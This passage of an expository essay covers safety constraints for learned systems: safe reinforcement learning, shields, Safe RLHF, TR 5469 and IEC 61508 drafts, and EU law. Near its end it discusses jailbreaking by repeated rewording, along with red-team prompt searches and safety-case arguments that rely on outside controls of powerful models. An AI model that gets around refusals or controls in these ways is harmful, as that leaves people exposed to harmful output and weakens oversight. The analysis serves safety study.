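| At most 0.1% of episodes cost more than 1 | Violated |
| The worst 10% of episodes cost at most 1 on average | Violated, since they average 10 |
| Every episode costs at most 1 | Violated |

A chance constraint limits the share of bad episodes. It comes closest to the probability of failure on demand, if each episode contains one demand. But it treats an episode with a cost of 2 like one with a cost of 100, so developers need a separate constraint for each severity of harm. A limit on the worst tenth of episodes accounts for severity. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes its use in medicine, where a treatment policy must limit rare but severe side effects. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*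 (2024) covers the strictest version, in which the total cost must stay within the limit with probability 1.

Developers can turn a chance constraint into a constraint on average cost by choosing how much each step costs. Suppose an episode has *n* steps and at most a share δ of episodes may contain an unsafe step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/*n* to each unsafe step and −δ/*n* to each safe one. An episode with *N* unsafe steps then costs *N* − δ in total. If the average cost per episode is at most zero, the average of *N* is at most δ. The share of episodes with at least one unsafe step can't exceed the average number of unsafe steps per episode, so it is also at most δ.

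This holds exactly if training gives later steps the same weight as earlier ones, but the rule is stricter than necessary. If δ is 1 in 100 and every bad episode contains ten unsafe steps, the rule permits only 1 bad episode in 1,000. It also doesn't solve the measurement problem, since the rare events still have to be observed during training.

Ray and colleagues also mention constraints that apply separately in every state, so that low risk in many quiet aisles cannot offset high risk at one corner. Such a constraint must account for what happens next, because the cost signal may still be zero when the vehicle is already too close to a person to stop.

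Training cannot always meet a stricter safety constraint. Tetteh and Fleming tried four stronger kinds of constraint on navigation tasks crowded with hazards, and in every case the reward collapsed before the worst tenth of episodes came within the limit. But on simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods controlled the worst cases while keeping their reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is possible where a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and successful. A company whose vehicles share narrow aisles with people may therefore gain more from building a separate walkway than from using a larger penalty in training.

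### Shields that block unsafe actions

The methods so far discourage unsafe actions, but the policy can still take them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents a program called a shield that prevents unsafe actions. It works much like the run-time monitors described earlier but also operates during training.

One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learning program opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save heating energy, without knowing how energy use depends on the water level. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out.

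The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and 6 litres could flow in during that time. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore fill the tank, and a rule that reacted only at 99 litres would act too late to prevent this.

Alshiekh and colleagues calculate such limits by treating the problem as a game. The environment may do anything that a simplified model allows, such as sending in the maximum flow, and the controller wins if it avoids a violation forever. The calculation finds every situation from which the controller can always win, and the shield blocks only actions that could lead out of this set. For the tank, the game had 602 states and the calculation took less than a second.

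A shield can give the learning program a list of permitted actions, or it can replace any unsafe action the program chooses. In the second arrangement, the program may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always corrects them, so the shield has to stay in place after training. In a simulated driving task, the shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

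All of this depends on the model being accurate. If 3 litres a second could flow into the tank, the shield would still allow the valve to be opened at 93 litres, which might bring the tank to 102. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main drawback of their approach, but consider it unavoidable because without one nobody could know which actions are unsafe.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained behind a perfect safety filter can in the long run earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails. A perfect filter replaces every action that could eventually make a failure unavoidable and leaves all others unchanged. The filtered policy is therefore always safe, and every safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so the best filtered policy is also the best safe one. With such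 a filter, safety can be handled separately from performance, and the task's developers don't need to know anything about the filter.

A perfect filter is hard to build because, according to Oh and colleagues, the standard exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about six continuous variables. Their Safety-Gymnasium tasks had more than 40, so they used a learned fallback policy in two filters. The first relied on a learned estimate of whether a situation was safe, and it let some violations through. The second simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback, and permitted the action only if the simulated car could still reach a known safe state, in this case a standstill. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the policies trained with it earned at least as much reward as those trained without a filter. The second filter was possible because the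 car, like the warehouse vehicle, could always stop safely.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Developers of chat models face a similar choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), workers compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Each preference has to cover both helpfulness and harm. If somebody asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the request better but a refusal is safer, so each worker has to decide alone how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

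In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had workers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Workers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers once for each quality. Their agreement with one another rose from 62 percent with a single ranking to 69 percent on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and harm labels. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive number and harmless ones a negative number.

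Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because that is hard to enforce through reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead, using a Lagrange multiplier. Averaging is riskier here than in Safety Gym, where a clean episode has zero cost, because a harmless answer has a negative cost that can offset a harmful one. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 each and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. Counting the harmless answers as zero would raise the average to 0.5, which exceeds the limit. Dai and colleagues can tighten the limit with an adjustable margin, but this does not rule out a single very harmful answer.

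Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, through three rounds of this training. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for new prompts that provoked harmful answers. On their test prompts, the share of answers that workers judged harmful fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent. Workers also found the final model considerably more helpful than the original. For comparison, the researchers trained models with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. High penalties sacrificed helpfulness and low ones sacrificed safety. Penalties of 1 and 2 came closer to a balance, but still improved the model less than the adjustable penalty did.

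These are good results for a small model, and they support the case for separate signals, but they are weaker evidence about integrity. The experiments covered only single questions and answers, and a combined cost model that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation misjudged the safety of about one answer in seven. Both scores also train the same network, so separating the signals does not prevent the side effects that later fine-tuning can have on refusals.

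Several successors change how the constraint works. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two that address the weakness of averages. HC-RLHF replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model produces an answer. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original approach to models that also process images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, so researchers do not all agree that the penalty has to adjust itself.

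### Whether prohibitions are easier to write than goals

Constraints help only if developers can write them correctly. Critics object that a cost function is as easy to get wrong as a reward function, so constrained training only moves the difficulty of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. If the developers of the warehouse vehicle define a close pass by the distance to a person's torso, the planner can satisfy the limit and still run over the person's feet.

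Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn a cost function from human judgements, just as they can learn a reward function, and Safe RLHF later did this. They also expect that dividing instructions into things to do and things not to do will make safety easier to learn, mainly because prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. A reward for assembling one product does little to teach a robot to assemble another, but a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. They present this as a conjecture.

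Later work gives it some support. Tomilin and colleagues found that transferring safety from one task to another helped on some of their hardest tasks. Oh and colleagues point out that developers can compute a safety filter once and use it for any number of tasks, as long as the machine's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. The warehouse company could therefore keep the same stop function if it retrained its planner to count stock instead of delivering goods.

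The condition about dynamics and failures is demanding. If the company fits the vehicle with a robotic arm for stock-taking, the arm can hit people while the vehicle is standing still, which the old prohibition does not cover. The company then needs a new hazard analysis, even though most of the old prohibitions still apply.

Ray and colleagues warn that a policy trained for a new goal may forget how to stay within its safety limits, even if the cost function has not changed. A shield outside the policy avoids this problem, because retraining the policy does not alter the shield. If the constraint exists only as a cost during training, developers have to apply it each time they retrain the policy and then measure the cost again.

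## What standards and law allow a learned component to do

Suppose the warehouse detector has passed its 1,200 encounters, and the company now wants it to help decide when the vehicle brakes. Engineers have few settled rules for this. According to the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition), mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

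The technical report contains a scheme for deciding what a company needs to show before it uses AI near a safety function. The scheme combines a technology class, based on how far known methods can assure the technology, with a usage level, based on the technology's role. The report offers the scheme only as an example, but the drafters of the next edition of IEC 61508 have adopted the technology classes.

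### Technology classes

Class I is for AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II is for AI that those standards cover only partly, if developers can identify extra requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough. If they cannot, the AI belongs to class III.

A component that learns from data can still be in class I. For example, a program might estimate the vehicle's braking deceleration from its last 1,000 stops. Engineers know the physics that connects speed, deceleration and stopping distance, so they can check the estimate against a measured stopping distance and reject any impossible value. No formula describes what a person looks like to a camera, so the people detector is in class II at best.

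One component can contain elements of different classes. The detector's network runs on library code that multiplies weights and signals. Engineers can review this code like any other program, so it is in class I. The trained network is more likely to be in class II or III.

To put the detector in class II, the developers look separately at how they collect the data, how they build a model from it, and how the model produces its output. For each stage they choose the properties it needs, such as robustness to changes in lighting, and find methods and acceptance criteria for those properties. The data requirements and separate encounters described earlier are evidence of this kind. The boundary between classes II and III therefore depends on what engineers currently know how to show. A new verification method could move a whole type of network from III to II, and two assessors could disagree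 about which class a particular network belongs in.

### Usage levels

The usage levels run from A1, where the AI can make decisions within a safety-related system, to D, where it cannot affect the safety function at all. The table combines them with the classes:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No known method |
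| A2 | In the safety-related system, but cannot make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No known method |
| B1 | Used only to develop the system, for a function that can make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No known method |
| B2 | Used only to develop the system, for a function that cannot | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No known method |
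| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No known method |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

A company can therefore use class III technology only at level D, where the existing standards apply to the separation between the network and the safety function. The company does not have to show anything about the network itself, because the safety function works the same way whatever the network does.

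Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning after the system goes into service. The technical report gives two reasons for caution. First, a system that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour that its developers tested. If the vehicle's detector updated itself every night, the results from the 1,200 encounters would apply only to an earlier version. Second, continued learning can reinforce common cases at the expense of rare ones. The detector is there to protect people the scanner misses. The vehicle meets about 40,000 people a year and the scanner misses 1 in 100,000, so it would meet such a person about once in two and a half years. A detector that learned from its own encounters would therefore get almost no practice at detecting them.

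### Four versions of the warehouse vehicle

The same vehicle could use AI in quite different roles:

| Version | What the learned component does | Usage level |
|---|---|---|
| Camera brake | Recognises people in camera images and triggers the brake | A1 |
| Lens check | Notices signs of a dirty scanner lens and alerts the staff | A2 |
| Route planner | Chooses routes and speeds, while the scanner and ordinary software stop the vehicle | C |
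| Battery forecast | Predicts on a separate office computer when to buy a new battery | D |

The camera brake needs a class II detector whose training is finished. The lens check needs the same, although it does not control the brake. Its requirements should be stricter the more the protection relies on it. A missed warning matters little if the staff also clean the lens every morning, but it could leave the vehicle unable to detect anyone if they clean the lens only after a warning. The battery forecast can use any technology and can keep learning, as long as the office computer cannot send commands to the vehicle.

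The route planner is the hardest component to classify. It fits level C because it affects how often the stop function has to act, and TR 5469 gives AI that changes how often a safety system has to act as an example of that level. It can seem to belong at level D because memory protection and time slots keep it from disturbing the stop function. With the scanner alone, the vehicle fails to stop for 1 person in 100,000, which at ten people an hour means once in 10,000 hours. If a new planner chooses shorter routes through busier aisles and the vehicle meets twenty people an hour, the failure rate doubles to once in 5,000 hours, even though the stop function's code and readings are unchanged.

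A planner has much less effect on the number of collisions where the only danger is that the protection fails. If the scanner fails, the next person arrives within minutes whether the vehicle meets ten people an hour or twenty, so the number of collisions depends almost entirely on how often the scanner fails. The company could therefore argue for level D if the stop function had no such blind spots, or if the planner could use only aisles that are closed to people. The definition of level D allows for this, because it mentions control of the AI's behaviour as well as segregation.

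This makes the technical report stricter than the Simplex architecture and the ASTM standard for run-time assurance, which both allow an unproven controller behind a good enough monitor. TR 5469 provides no accepted way to use a class III planner at level C, even behind a monitor. This restriction is reasonable when the monitor's success depends on how often, or in which situations, the planner triggers it. But if engineers have shown that the monitor works from every state the planner can reach, triggering it often adds little risk, and treating the planner as level D would make more sense.

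### A worked example at level D

Flehmig and colleagues placed their hydrogen forecasting system at level D. Because the emergency shutdown works without the forecast, they argued that a fault in the AI might cause unnecessary action but could not compromise safety. They also noted that this level would allow the models to keep updating in operation, although their design does not include updating.

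They still added protection around the models, more than a component with no influence on safety would seem to need. An input guard checks the format and range of the sensor data. A monitoring component looks for inputs unlike the training data and for unusual activity inside the models, and an operator can override the output.

The reason is probably that the forecast has some influence. It is meant to let operators act early so that the shutdown is needed less often, which fits the report's example of level C. A wrong forecast could also reassure an operator who would otherwise have closed a valve. The design is safe as long as the shutdown is reliable enough to handle every leak without the forecast. If the company later argued that the forecast prevents half of all shutdowns, and therefore accepted a less reliable shutdown, the AI would become part of the protection. The usage level depends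 on what the company claims for the AI as well as on the wiring, and those claims can change long after the engineers finish the design.

### AI that writes or tests the safety software

Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that is never installed in the vehicle. A language model that writes code for the stop function probably belongs at B1, since the finished function brakes automatically. A language model is very likely in class III, so the table, read literally, gives no accepted way to use it.

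This looks too strict. The model's output is ordinary code, which engineers can read, test and verify like a colleague's. If they apply the full methods for the required SIL, it hardly matters who wrote it. The risk is greater when a model does the checking. If it wrongly passes the stop function in review and nobody else checks, the fault ends up in the vehicle.

The next edition of IEC 61508 will have a binding annex on how much confidence developers can place in software tools. Its 2025 draft grades tools by how they are used and requires evidence to match each grade. Car makers get less help, because ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

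### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition brings the technology classes into the field's central standard. In the draft of Part 1 that IEC circulated for a vote in February 2025, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software only when used together with a new document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft leaves out class III, though IEC notes in the scope that integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A company could therefore run a class III network on a SIL 2 processor, but the SIL would cover failures of the chip and not the network's ability to recognise people.

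The 2025 draft of Part 3, on software, has a broader scope than Part 1. The version IEC published for comment covers classes I, II and III and does not make class II depend on TS 22440, though a note refers readers to it. Taken literally, this would admit technology for which nobody knows a sufficient method. The difference is probably a drafting error, since the two parts also cite different clause numbers for the same definitions. Developers may use Part 3 only with Part 1, so Part 1's narrower scope would probably prevail.

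Neither part contains guidance on how to assure a neural network. According to the foreword of IEC's draft of Part 3, coverage of AI is "limited to the references in Scope to external guidance". The draft has an annex on "data driven systems", but it covers programs that engineers configure with data, such as a signalling program that they adapt to a station by entering its track layout.

The final vote on both parts closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's summary of changes for Part 1 still includes a clarification of the scope for AI, by technology class, but its summary for Part 3 no longer mentions AI. The 61508 Association expects the new edition to appear in early 2027, and until then the 2010 edition remains in force.

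Class II depends on TS 22440 because the standard's existing requirements cover only part of what can go wrong with a learned component. Engineers generally cannot calculate the probability of systematic failures, but the 2025 drafts let a company that has met all the requirements claim that a safety function meets its target failure rate. Critics such as Redmill doubt this inference even for ordinary software. For a learned component, a company could meet every existing requirement and still have no basis for the claim. TS 22440 is supposed to supply the missing requirements for class II, but there are none it could supply for class III.

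### The state of TS 22440

TS 22440 is a technical specification, a type of document that ISO and IEC use when a subject is not yet ready for a full international standard. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to the project description from DIN, the German standards body, Part 1 has the same broad scope as the technical report. It covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that protect people from a system using AI, and AI that helps to design or verify safety functions. Developers are meant to use it alongside the functional safety standard for their industry.

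The specification is not finished. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026, according to the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development in October. If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, it will accept a company's class II detector on condition that the company follows a specification that has not yet been published. The company could work from the technical report and a draft in the meantime, but an assessor would have no agreed text to assess it against.

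### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation has the same problem, since DO-178C expects developers to trace code back to written requirements, and nobody can trace a network's weights this way. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. It adds a development process for the data and the model, and mainly covers models that developers train before approval and then freeze. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 AI roadmap similarly distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI, which changes in operation.

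The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts applications by how people and AI share the work. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 the two work as a team, and at Level 3 the AI is highly autonomous. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, which covers Levels 1 and 2, developers have to define the conditions in which the component will operate and provide "learning assurance", evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the data and the training. In November 2025 EASA issued its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI.

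EASA's levels and TR 5469's usage levels can rank the same component differently. A system that warns pilots about a "No Entry" sign only assists them, so EASA would put it at Level 1. But if the airport relied on that warning to prevent collisions, the system would be part of the safety-related system and therefore at usage level A2. A company that looked only at how much authority the AI has could underestimate how much people depend on it.

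### Safety components in European law

The EU's AI Act uses the distinction between safety and performance to decide which products face its strictest rules. It defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function for a product or an AI system, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. AI in a product counts as high-risk if EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product, and either the manufacturer intends the AI as a safety component or the AI is itself the product.

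In a lift, for example, a learned component that keeps the doors from closing on someone fulfils a safety function, so the manufacturer has to manage risks, document the data, arrange human oversight and meet requirements on accuracy and robustness. These obligations don't apply to a component that shortens the wait by predicting which floor the next call will come from, because it doesn't fulfil a safety function and people only wait longer if it fails.

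The Act's definition goes further than the engineers' one. In IEC 61508, software becomes safety-related because engineers designate it as part of the protection. Under the second half of the Act's definition, a component can also qualify because its failure would be dangerous, even if nobody planned to rely on it for protection. This would cover a lift controller that could start the lift with the doors open. But the wording refers to failure and malfunction, and a learned component can endanger people while working as its developers built it. Courts may have to decide whether a detector that misses 1 person in 400, as its specification allows, has malfunctioned.

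In 2026 the EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The rules for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Those for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components of road traffic and of water, gas and electricity supply, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The political agreement behind these changes, reached in May 2026, also narrowed what counts as a safety component, in effect writing the distinction between safety and performance requirements into the Act. AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance do not automatically fall under the high-risk rules, provided that their failure creates no risk to health or safety.

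The same agreement removed machinery from the Act's direct scope so that manufacturers do not have to satisfy two sets of rules for one machine. Cars and aircraft were already outside that direct scope because they have their own laws. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, is therefore the most important law for the warehouse vehicle.

The regulation requires an outside body to examine components and embedded systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, so a manufacturer cannot certify these alone. The rule would cover the camera brake if its behaviour counts as self-evolving, but not the route planner, as long as the scanner and ordinary software provide the protection. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason, as well as an engineering one, to keep machine learning out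 of the stop function.

The wording is unclear on whether a network that developers train and then freeze is "self-evolving". In everyday language, it stopped evolving when training ended. But the difficulties that led lawmakers to require an outside examination, such as opacity and dependence on data, remain in a frozen network, so a cautious manufacturer would assume that the rule applies.

The regulation also requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and that it be possible to correct the machine at all times. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year. The law thus allows a safety function that keeps learning, although TR 5469 does not provide for one. A manufacturer who builds one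 would have to convince the outside body that it is safe without a recognised standard to follow, and the first applicants will probably freeze their networks.

### Whether the method works for general-purpose models

All of these rules depend on knowing the particular machine and how it will be used. Engineers know what the warehouse vehicle weighs, where it drives, whom it might hit and what it should do in an emergency. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chat assistants, may write a poem for one person and operate a company's computers for another. Its developer does not know what equipment it will control, if any, and often cannot name a safe state for it.

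Functional safety already has a way to handle components whose makers do not know the final use. A manufacturer can sell a processor or an operating system with a safety manual that states what the component does and under what conditions the claims hold. The company that builds the machine then does the hazard analysis. The draft third edition keeps this arrangement and adds that such a component does not receive a final SIL of its own. The developer of a general-purpose model could provide a similar manual, and each company that used the model would assign a usage level for its own product. A chat model could be at level D if it answered questions about the warehouse's opening hours, but would be at A1 if it controlled the brake.

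The manual would be much less useful if the buyer trained the model further. Ullrich and colleagues consider it impractical to validate a pre-trained model before adapting it to a task, because fine-tuning changes the weights and makes the earlier evidence obsolete. The final component needs new evidence, based on the data for its own task. A buyer who does not change the weights is in a better position, but still has to show that the developer's tests resemble the new use.

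Some researchers want to apply the method to the model itself. In 2022 Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and colleagues at OpenAI published a hazard analysis for Codex, a model that writes code. They identified ways it could contribute to harm, such as suggesting insecure code to programmers who trust it too much, and graded the possible consequences. The analysis was possible because Codex has a fairly definite use, even though the programs it writes can be for anything.

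For broader models, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed in 2024 that developers set thresholds for the risk they will accept, much as a chemical company decides how many explosions it can tolerate. They recommended using these risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model can substantially help someone build a weapon. They thought risk estimates were not yet reliable enough to decide directly whether to release a model. Similarly, companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models define tiers of risk, mainly by capability, and decide in advance which are acceptable and with what margin.

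In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described ways a developer could argue in a safety case that a powerful model will not cause a catastrophe. The developer could show that the model is unable to cause one, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm. The developer might also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust. The first argument resembles making the vehicle too light and slow to hurt anyone, and the second resembles adding a monitor. Engineers know how to examine both. If developers rely on the model's good behaviour, the learned component is itself the protection. Under TR 5469, such a component is probably class III technology at level A1, the combination furthest from any accepted method.

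### Why the comparison may fail

The arithmetic of functional safety is hard to apply to a chat model's refusals because attackers can search for requests that the model will fail to refuse. Suppose people ask a model for help with a certain attack 10,000 times a year, and its developer can tolerate one harmful answer a year. The refusal may then fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, which is about the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Nobody chooses the temperature of an overheating reactor to make its trip fail, but an attacker can try one wording after another. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the probability of at least one harmful answer after 10,000 attempts is 63 percent.

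The IEC drafts require engineers to consider malicious acts in the hazard analysis but leave the countermeasures to security standards. This division works for the vehicle, where a locked network port keeps most attackers away from the stop function. It works less well for a chat model, because attackers use the same text box as everyone else. Functional safety therefore offers little help with deliberate misuse, which is a major concern developers and governments have with these models.

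A safe state is also harder to find. Refusing is often the best equivalent of applying the brake, but a refusal may harm a person who needs to know what to do about an overdose. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. Once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can switch off all the copies.

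Khlaaf's 2023 paper for the security company Trail of Bits, "Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems", raised a more basic objection, that measuring how well a model follows intentions mixes safety requirements with performance requirements. AI developers often treat a model as safe if it does what its developers or users intended, which they call alignment. In safety engineering, a system is safe if it does not harm people, and both intended behaviour and mistakes can cause harm. The warehouse scanner at waist height worked as its designers intended and missed every worker who knelt. A model can likewise injure someone by following an instruction, while ignoring one may only waste the user's time.

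Alignment can be one way to meet a safety requirement, as an accurate detector can, but it cannot determine what the requirement should be. Alignment researchers could fairly argue that people who give instructions normally intend that nobody gets hurt, so a model that fully understood their intentions would avoid most harm. They could also argue that a capable model pursuing an aim nobody gave it would itself be a hazard. A hazard analysis is still needed to identify harms that the people giving instructions have overlooked, and to show that departures from their intentions lead to a specific harm.

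Khlaaf proposes limiting the system to defined operating conditions and assessing it under those conditions, as car makers do when they restrict automated driving to certain roads and weather. This is practical for a model that reads X-rays in one hospital department. But such limits would remove much of a general-purpose model's value to its developer, who wants to sell one model for thousands of uses.

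Even with a defined use, someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable. In 2025 Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, criticised AI companies for promoting weaker thresholds than society has long demanded of nuclear and defence systems, and for justifying them by the need to win a race. The standards are not entirely consistent about who should decide. IEC 61508 bases tolerable risk on the current values of society, whereas TR 5469 bases it on the current state of the art. Under TR 5469's wording, a risk could become tolerable because no developer knows how to reduce it.

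American policy has borrowed one element of functional safety, independent assessment. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to major new models before and after release so it could test them. A functional safety assessor checks a system against requirements that come from its hazards. No comparable requirements exist yet for these models, so an outside evaluator can measure what a model can do but has no agreed way to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.
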